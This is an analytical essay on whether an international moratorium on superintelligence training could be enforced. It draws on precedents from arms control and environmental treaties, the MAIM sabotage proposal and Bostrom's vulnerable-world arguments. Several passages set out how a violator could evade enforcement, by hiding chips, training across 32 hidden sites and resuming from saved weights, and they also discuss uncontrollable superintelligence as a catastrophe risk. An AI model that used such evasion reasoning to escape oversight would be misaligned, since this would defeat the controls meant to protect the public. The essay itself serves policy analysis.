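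In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lesser sentences. The state news agency Xinhua reported that the defendants had forged ethical-review documents. In 2021 China made implanting a gene-edited human embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

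No further birth had been publicly confirmed by late 2025. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he has not reported a pregnancy. But interest has continued. He Jiankui returned to research after his release in 2022, and in 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

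The punishment probably helped deter others, but it is hard to say how much. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and the technique could cause unintended mutations. Parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually have embryos screened instead. There was little to gain, so even a modest threat might have been enough. A company that expected to make trillions of dollars from a superintelligence would be much harder to deter.

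Inspectors also can't count on violations coming to light as this one did. He Jiankui publicised the work himself because he wanted scientific credit. Someone else could have edited embryos in a private clinic, told nobody, and left no sign of it for years. A secret AI developer could profit from its model's work without revealing that the model existed, so it would have no need to publish. But a frontier training run needs a huge number of registered chips, while embryo editing needs only ordinary laboratory equipment. A moratorium would therefore work partly by denying developers those chips, whereas deterrence was the only safeguard in He's case.

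The damage from a violation also differs. Three children may have to live with the effects of He Jiankui's experiment, which is a serious wrong, but the ban was still worth enforcing afterwards. If the first violation of a moratorium produced an uncontrollable superintelligence, governments might have no chance to tighten the law.

### The return of a banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam until scientists found that it destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out production worldwide by 2010. Global emissions fell from roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to little more than 50,000, most of which leaked from old foam and equipment.

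In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen again, by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Old foam could not easily explain the rise, so somebody was probably making new CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported the same year that 18 companies in China had admitted using it, and it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

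In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used wind data to trace emissions detected at stations in South Korea and Japan back to their source. They estimated that the region was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because few stations were placed to detect emissions from many other parts of the world.

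Chinese authorities inspected foam manufacturers and acted against illegal producers. Montzka and colleagues later estimated that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, close to the level before the violation. The ban eventually worked, even though many small firms had broken it for profit, and emissions fell soon after the odds of getting caught rose. This fits Nagin's findings well, although the timing alone can't prove that enforcement caused the whole decline.

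Under the Montreal Protocol, more than five years passed between the start of the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the first public report of it. A developer breaking an AI moratorium with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^27 FLOP in under ten months. If detection were as slow as it was for CFC-11, most violations would be discovered after the model was finished.

CFC-11 can also be detected from abroad. The gas escapes and drifts across borders, so scientists could measure it in South Korea without China's permission, whereas training releases nothing comparable into the air. The foam makers did have one advantage over AI developers, because they could make or buy the gas without equipment from a few closely watched factories. But they could also switch to a legal substitute at a small extra cost once the inspectors arrived, while a company that wants superintelligence has no legal substitute. The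 Chinese government was not trying to acquire CFC-11 for itself, so it had little reason to protect the offenders. A government might have more reason to protect a state-backed AI project.

Violating a ban can do lasting damage even if compliance later recovers. Montzka and colleagues estimated that the illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam and other products, which will leak out over decades. Similarly, an illegally trained model would still exist after its makers were arrested if anyone kept a copy of the weights.

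### Would only the reckless remain?

Critics object that a ban would stop careful developers, who obey the law, while reckless ones continued. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its pause commitment. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* applies it to countries, arguing that "unilateral disarmament does not work" and that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to deter states such as North Korea. Dealing with such states is a separate problem from deterring companies.

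The objection is strong against voluntary pledges. A company that pauses on its own gives up customers, staff and investment, and its less careful rivals can pick them up. It is also fairly strong against a ban in only one country. But an international ban would take those resources away from the reckless developers too. They would lose three things that they can't easily replace:

- **Money.** A site with 100,000 H100s needs about $3.1 billion worth of chips. A criminal enterprise can't raise that on the stock market, and it would have trouble selling a forbidden model openly to recover the cost.
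- **Chips.** Factories would deliver new chips only to monitored facilities. Fithian told Nautilus that even the whole of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so an outlaw company would start very far behind. With 5,000 hidden H100s, it would need at least six and a half years to match the computation that went into GPT-6 Astra.
- **Staff.** Most leading researchers could earn a good living legally. An outlaw would have to recruit from those willing to risk prison, without advertising the job, and every approach could reach an informant.

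Reckless developers also benefit from the work of careful ones. They copy published methods, train their models on the outputs of better ones, and hire people who have worked at leading companies. If those companies stopped, reckless developers would have less to copy and would have to solve the next problems themselves. They would probably slow down considerably, though they might still improve on what was already public.

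This answer works best for training runs at the scale of today's frontier. But a violator can break the MIRI limit with about $9 million worth of chips, which a wealthy individual could buy without investors and run with a few loyal employees. Losing funding and staff would barely matter to such a violator, and losing access to new chips would matter only if the registry showed that a few hundred were missing. As algorithms improve, more of the dangerous runs could fall into this range.

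A ban would also hinder safety research. Careful developers study their own most advanced models to learn how such systems fail, and they would have no new ones to study. They could continue with existing models, and governments could authorise some supervised research, but if a violator did build something more capable, its opponents would have little experience with anything like it. The most likely violators would be people who do not fear prison or ruin, or whose government had promised to protect them.

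## What happens when a state refuses or cheats?

Members of a moratorium could probably contain a small country that refused to join by cutting off its supply of AI chips. They could not do this to the United States or China, and as of the end of 2026 neither has agreed to stop. A state that joined and then left, or cheated in secret, would already have chips. The other members might then have only weeks or months to decide whether to attack its data centres.

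### Where governments stand

President Trump uses "superintelligence", or SI, to mean all AI, including today's chatbots. On 19 November 2026 he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He said AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management.

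At home, the Trump administration relies on promises. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits. A former government negotiator argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nobody can breach such wording. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. None of these steps limits the size of a training run.

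A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It also calls for international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The bill is still in committee, and Sanders plans to revive it in January. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

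In September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected them to share methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this promise appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

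China sounds more open to international rules. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. But Xi also promotes open-source AI and has proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Publishing the weights of capable models would make a moratorium harder to enforce.

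The US government is gaining experience in denying chips to a rival. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The United States and nine partners had just signed a declaration on protecting technology supply chains, but Asianet Newsable's list of signatories does not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based. These measures are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, so they would need a different purpose and a wider membership to support a moratorium.

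### Three ways to break with a moratorium

A state might stay out of the agreement, leave it openly, or remain in it and cheat in secret. The same responses are available in all three cases, but they work better in some than in others.

| Response | State that never joins | State that leaves openly | State that cheats in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of chips and cloud access | Strong if it has few chips and no advanced factories | Too late for the chips it holds | Limits the hidden stock, if the registers are accurate |
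| Sanctions | Members can prepare them years ahead | Can begin on the day it gives notice | Need proof that other governments accept |
| Sabotage | Possible at known sites | Possible, and inspectors know the sites well | Needs no public proof, but someone has to find the site |
| Military strikes | Possible, at the risk of war | Possible, at the risk of war | Useless until someone finds the site |

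### States that never join

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and all three have nuclear weapons. The Washington Free Beacon counts them and North Korea as four new nuclear powers since ratification, and calls this the main argument against a similar treaty for AI. The count is slightly unfair, since Israel probably had a bomb before 1970. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

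The article attributes nuclear restraint mostly to American power. Allies such as South Korea and Japan did without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them, and politicians in both countries are now reconsidering that choice. American protection probably explains much of the restraint, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave each country some assurance that its neighbours would not build nuclear weapons. A moratorium would need similar guarantees for states that feared falling behind.

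A moratorium would also need a better record than nuclear nonproliferation. The world has survived nine nuclear powers, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as the moratorium's supporters believe, the moratorium would fail if even one state built it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, accepts this but argues that a moratorium can work even if some states don't join.

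It argues that a state outside the agreement would have very little to build superintelligence with, even if it wanted to. Members would not sell outsiders AI chips or the machines for making them. Monitoring inside members' data centres would stop outsiders from renting chips there, and the chips outsiders already own would gradually fail. Members would also ban their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or equipping forbidden research anywhere in the world.

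To reward countries for joining, members would offer access to supervised computing for useful applications, and wealthier members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, which would protect careful companies from cheaper foreign competitors that had no safety rules to follow. Pearce points out in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that a company could train illegally in one country and sell the results in another. No single country can review everything a multinational company does, so members would have to share what they know.

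The team lists several ways countries outside the coalition could still weaken the moratorium. A few leading researchers who moved abroad could greatly help a foreign project. Members could hide forbidden research in a country without inspectors. The coalition would also have to monitor each outsider, and small states might stay out to avoid paying for this. Outsiders could keep improving algorithms, although the team thinks a state with few chips would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage. That may be optimistic, because even at the slowest published rate of progress, 1,000 H100s could match what a 10^27 FLOP training run achieves today within about four years. A small state would struggle to make such progress alone, but it could use whatever researchers elsewhere published or leaked.

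#### A coalition without China

The argument assumes that China is a founding member. The team says that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country with its own chip industry and, by Epoch AI's estimates, about 2 million H100-equivalents.

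If China could connect all those chips, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks. Waiting for the chips to fail would take too long. If 5% failed each year, 60% would still work after ten years, and Huawei would have made many more by then. Export controls could keep China well behind the United States, but they couldn't hold it below any of the proposed limits.

The other responses would also be weak. China could answer sanctions with its own, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It also has nuclear weapons, so a military strike could start a catastrophic war. The coalition would be unable to stop China from catching up, perhaps within the six months that Scher and colleagues guess, and American support for the pause would probably collapse.

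Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to use chip denial for a less ambitious purpose. He asks the US government to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres. The aim is to preserve the American lead and give companies room to develop AI more carefully (InfoCom (2026), *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*). His earlier essay also called for coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). These two aims conflict somewhat, because a government that expects to lose access to chips whatever it does has less reason to accept inspectors.

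A moratorium without the United States, which gets most of the world's new AI computing power, would be even less workable. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory cut off its supply of new chips, but Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. A moratorium therefore requires American participation.

### States that leave openly

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, international inspectors analysed samples from its nuclear site at Yongbyon and concluded that the country had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty.

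The United States detected the violation years before North Korea tested a bomb. In 1994 it drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon but thought North Korea might retaliate by shelling Seoul, which is close to the border. Instead it negotiated a freeze on plutonium production, which held until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. It carried out five more tests as sanctions tightened.

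Other states detected North Korea's nuclear programme early enough to stop it, but none was willing to accept the consequences of using force. Sanctions made North Korea poorer but didn't persuade it to stop. The wider record of sanctions is disputed. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, counted 34% of 204 cases as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five. Even successful sanctions usually take years, and a state with a large stock of chips might need only weeks to complete a banned training run.

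The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice and doesn't require it to give up what it built as a member. The stricter MIRI draft requires a departing state to help make its large chip clusters and other dangerous assets unusable during a 12-month notice period, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. But a government that wanted to race would have no reason to help. If it expelled the inspectors and kept a million H100-equivalents, it could pass 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. The notice period would protect other countries only if they could disable the chips at the start, for example because the chips needed licences that those countries had to renew.

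#### The deal that its enforcer left

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran failed for a different reason. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and to keep no more than 300 kg of it. In return, other countries lifted sanctions. Inspectors monitored Iran's program with cameras, seals and regular visits, and repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the main limits.

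The United States left anyway in May 2018. President Trump argued that the deal was too weak, partly because some limits would expire and partly because it ignored Iran's missiles. He restored American sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. By 2024, US officials thought Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in a week or two, instead of the year the deal had aimed for.

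Inspections could not save an agreement that one of its most powerful members no longer wanted. A moratorium might have to last for decades, through many American elections and changes of leadership in China. Each new government would inherit limits it had not negotiated and face companies that wanted them lifted. A leader who disliked the limits might withdraw even if inspections showed that the other side was complying.

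The Iran deal's procedure for restoring sanctions would be worth copying. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted sanctions back could veto that vote, and no member could use its veto to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Automatic penalties would also prevent the United States and China from using their vetoes in the MIRI draft to block punishment, at least on paper.

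### States that cheat in secret

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons completely but provided for no inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines while secretly developing weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

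In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly raised its suspicions the next year but could not prove them, and some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible. The best evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

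An AI project that size would be harder to hide today, because its data centres would be visible to satellites and the chip registers would show gaps. The greater worry is that governments can have strong evidence of cheating and decide that something else matters more. The Biological Weapons Convention lets members take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and no government filed one. Even after Pasechnik's defection, British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev mostly in private, since they did not want to weaken him or endanger other arms negotiations.

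Inspections alone do not solve the problem of cheating. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. It also ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it at the site they visited. Inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then created stronger inspection rights, including access to undeclared places, but each country can choose whether to accept them.

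Secret cheating also makes a coalition slow to respond. Suppose American intelligence was 70% sure that a building in another country held a forbidden training run. It might not want to reveal its source, and other governments would remember that similar claims about Iraq in 2003 were wrong. Bombing the building would be reckless if it might be a factory, but waiting for certainty could let the run finish. The members would need to agree in advance on less drastic steps for doubtful cases, such as cutting power to the building until inspectors had seen inside. If the state refused, stronger action would be easier to justify.

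### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think states could restrain each other without a treaty by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

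If one state raced for superintelligence, its rivals would fear either domination or an AI that nobody could control. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Every state could foresee this, so none would have much to gain from racing. The rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, perhaps by hacking in to corrupt a training run. If this failed, they could openly attack power plants or data centres with cyberweapons, and eventually with bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this standoff already exists, because data centres are so easy to attack. They suggest that states make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, and by building large data centres far from cities.

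A nuclear power can retaliate after it has been attacked, whereas sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival succeeds. The attacker must know about the project, recognise how far it has got and hit the right equipment in time. But successful sabotage denies the rival what it hoped to gain, as a timely inspection would, so the prospect of it could deter even a state that did not fear punishment.

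Critics, including Peter Wildeford and the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that the threat would work, partly because they see no clear line for states to enforce. AI companies improve their models a little at a time, and a bid for superintelligence may look much like ordinary commercial development. A state might attack too early, or keep hesitating because no single step seemed worth a war.

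A moratorium could supply the missing line for when to use force, since a breach of a FLOP limit is far easier to recognise than a bid for dominance. But nobody would believe a threat to bomb a data centre over a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is smaller than many that companies have already completed. Governments would do better to respond to small violations with shutdowns or fines and reserve force for runs close to the size they considered dangerous.

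A second difficulty is that military strikes may only delay training. Suppose a state spreads a year-long training run over 32 hidden sites, and its rivals destroy half of them after six months. The remaining sites could continue from a saved copy of the model and finish six months later than planned. The attackers also can't bomb an algorithm or be sure of destroying every copy of the model's weights.

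Past attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded its secret weapons work. Israel also bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban on AI. That attack badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran then restricted inspections, and inspectors could no longer verify where its roughly 440 kg of highly enriched uranium was. A coalition that bombed a data centre might likewise lose inspectors' access to all the others.

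The third objection is escalation. None of the countries bombed in these cases had nuclear weapons. China and the United States do, and either government might mistake an attack on a data centre in its territory for the start of a larger war. Fear of sabotage could also lead states to bury their data centres and hide their progress. Their rivals would then know less and have more reason to attack early.

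Defenders of MAIM can reply that sabotage doesn't have to be certain to succeed. A state may hold back if it expects repeated delays and a serious crisis. This makes MAIM a plausible backup for a moratorium, especially against an exposed project in a weaker state. It is a poor substitute for inspections between the United States and China, because each would have to guess from outside when the other was getting close to superintelligence.

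### Would a government that understood the danger still cheat?

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a state would not cheat. If superintelligence would kill everyone, including the leaders who ordered it and their children, building it is suicide. Even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders want to live. On this view, people who expect cheating are imagining leaders who think they have a 95% chance of gaining great power and a 5% chance of causing extinction. Andrea Miotti argues similarly in *Persuasion* that it is in no country's interest for anyone, itself included, to build a technology that could overpower every government.

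A simple calculation shows how much depends on what leaders believe. Let q be the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe, W the value of building it and keeping control, and L the loss from a catastrophe. Compared with honouring the ban, and ignoring the risk of getting caught, cheating looks worthwhile if:

(1 − q)·W > q·L, which is the same as q < W/(W + L)

A leader who considers catastrophe ten times as bad as success is good would cheat if the chance of catastrophe were below about 9%, and comply if it were higher. AI researchers disagree about whether the risk is as high as 10%, so a government that wanted to build superintelligence could easily find experts to reassure it.

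The case for restraint weakens if the leader expects a rival to cheat. Suppose a rival is certain to build superintelligence, and the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever gets there first. Restraint then does nothing to reduce the risk, and it leaves the rival in control if things go well. Racing looks better at any probability of catastrophe below 100%, so even a leader who thinks the danger is 90% might race. A government that understood the danger would therefore also need good evidence that others were complying before it held back.

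The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist at Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. President Nixon had ended the US offensive programme in 1969, but the convention gave the Soviet Union no way to check. Regular inspections might have removed that excuse for cheating, although Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway.

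North Korea is also a weaker example than it seems. It understood the dangers of nuclear weapons and built them anyway, because having them made an invasion less likely. It has refrained only from using them. If superintelligence is fatal once it exists, leaders would have to be convinced of the danger before anyone built it, without evidence as clear as Hiroshima.

Some people who take the danger seriously are still building more capable AI. Wang, who helped propose MAIM, is now Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA, he wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He called for AI researchers to take a different path but did not call for a halt. Governments could reason the same way and conclude that the danger is real but that they would handle it better than their rivals.

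*If Anyone Builds It* argues that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all plainly said they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, hardly any leader would want to test them, even one who remained unconvinced. The argument is persuasive for a state without nuclear weapons or powerful allies. But North Korea did test the great powers, and in 1994 they held back from attacking it because of what its artillery could do to Seoul.

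## Why would the last few violators remain a problem?

A moratorium that 99% of capable groups obeyed could still fail within a couple of years, because a single group that secretly trained a superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The remaining violators would mostly be people not deterred by prison, so governments would have to prevent them from getting the necessary chips. That is practical while a dangerous training run takes thousands of specialised chips. If a few became enough, governments might have to monitor people instead of chips, which would cost far more and endanger everyone's freedom.

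### Why 99% compliance is not 99% safety

Most laws still work when a few people break them. If companies pay 99% of the tax they owe, the government loses only 1% of that revenue. A ban on superintelligence would be different if its supporters are right about the danger, because the first violator to succeed could cause all of the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

Suppose m violators remain, and each has a chance q of succeeding in a given year, independently of the others. Each fails with probability 1 − q, so they all fail with probability (1 − q)^m. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

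P = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If 1,000 groups had the means to violate the ban and 99% complied, ten violators would remain. If each had a 5% chance of success per year, the chance that at least one would succeed in a given year would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Compliance of 99.9% would leave a single violator and reduce that chance to 5% a year. But over ten years, that one group would have about a 40% chance of success, the same as ten groups in one year.

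| Capable groups | Compliance | Remaining violators | Each one's yearly chance | Chance of a success in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 5% | 40% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 on average | 5% | 1% | 10% |

These inputs are invented, since nobody knows how many groups would try or how often they would succeed, so the formula is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating the risk. If chip controls left only 20 groups able to violate the ban, 99% compliance would give a risk of about 1% a year, lower than the risk from 99.9% compliance among 1,000 groups. Cutting the ten-year risk to 1% through compliance alone would require 99.998% compliance among the 1,000 groups, which means only about a 2% chance that even one of them was trying.

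The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because every violator would face the same technical obstacles. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody can train a dangerous model on hardware small enough to hide, and that otherwise each group has a 50% chance of success per year. Each group's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds falls from 40% to 10%. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 5%.

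So the formula overstates the risk when violators share the same obstacles. But those obstacles could disappear for everyone at once, for example if somebody leaked a much more efficient training method, so ten years without incident would be weak evidence that the next year would be safe. Violators might also pool their chips or learn from each other's failures.

### What if nuclear weapons had been easy to make?

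In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, physicists could not have kept the method secret, because they would have had to explain to colleagues why they should avoid the subject, and others would have rediscovered it anyway. Governments could not have eliminated metal and glass either, and Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities.

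Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very diverse motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

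Some people would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". The number needed to do so depends on how much damage each can do. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, it might take hundreds of people, each destroying a city. Bostrom also considers a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions from a single release. One successful team would be enough, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years in that case. A superintelligence that a small team could train on a few hundred hidden chips would pose the same kind of problem.

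For now, the danger comes mainly from large companies and governments. Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligence as a case where a few powerful actors have strong incentives to take risks that fall on everyone, and today's large companies and governments fit that description well. Small groups become a serious concern only as dangerous training runs come to need less computing power.

Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, not to want it would reduce the risk from small groups by only 5 to 10%. He reasons that nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be about equally likely to let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range covers about four factors of ten, and halving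 the number of potential attackers is equivalent to 0.3 of one factor, so it would prevent a catastrophe in about 8% of cases.

By the earlier formula, cutting the number of violators from ten to five would lower the yearly risk from 40% to 23%. But the formula assumes that each violator has a modest, known chance of success, whereas Bostrom includes technologies so dangerous that one willing person anywhere would be enough.

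The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports him. They are more than 80 years old, and as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had them. Bostrom would answer that this was luck, because the bomb happened to need a rare material.

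### The unilateralist's curse

Someone with good intentions can also cause a disaster. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who could each take some action alone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each can misjudge whether the action would do good. If it would do harm, most will judge correctly and refrain, but the most optimistic person may still go ahead, and one person acting is enough to cause the harm. The larger the group, the more optimistic its most optimistic member is likely to be.

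Suppose the true value of the action is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person wrongly judges the action to be good if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability p of about 16%. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for the remaining violators. The chance is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

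In one of the paper's imagined examples, 20 countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth does it anyway. In a real case from 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia because he thought a few could do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

Some AI researchers may sincerely think that superintelligence is safe and that a ban is a terrible mistake. If 1,000 people could build it, the one who did so in secret would probably be among the most optimistic about its safety, which is a reason to doubt that person's judgement even without knowing their arguments.

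Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model with four people, each should act only if the action's value seems to be at least one standard deviation above zero. People can also defer to the law or hold a vote. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the risks. They resumed under new guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

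The paper also considers a serious objection, that people are sometimes right to act against their colleagues' judgment. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. He would not have done so if he had always deferred to his colleagues. But a scientist who objects to a moratorium can publish the objection without building the forbidden system. A mistaken leak also could not have killed everyone, as a superintelligent AI might.

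The same mathematics applies when any one member of a group can block an action. If every government had to agree before a moratorium could end, the most cautious one could keep it in force long after it was safe to lift. The delay would be bad in itself, and it might also lead some critics who had been complying to violate the moratorium.

### Why ideology defeats deterrence

Several well-known thinkers have argued that humans should welcome more intelligent successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described future machines as humanity's descendants, which would eventually outgrow their parents. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it.

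Others think that people would die because of a delay. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. About 60 million people die each year. Someone who expected superintelligence to cure ageing and most diseases soon after its creation could attribute hundreds of millions of deaths to a ten-year pause. Bostrom describes a similar view, the "bleeding world hypothesis": for someone who cares mainly about people already alive, the world keeps losing value as those people age and die.

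Holding such a view is very different from breaking a law. These writers made their arguments openly and did not tell readers in any of the three works to train a model in secret. Many people consider animal experiments deeply immoral, but hardly any break into laboratories. Most opponents of a moratorium would probably lobby against it, vote against it and obey it.

A government that used people's opinions to identify those whom punishment wouldn't deter would mostly accuse innocent people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of 8.3 billion, that would be more than 8,300 people. A test that wrongly accused only 1% of innocent people would accuse about 83 million of them.

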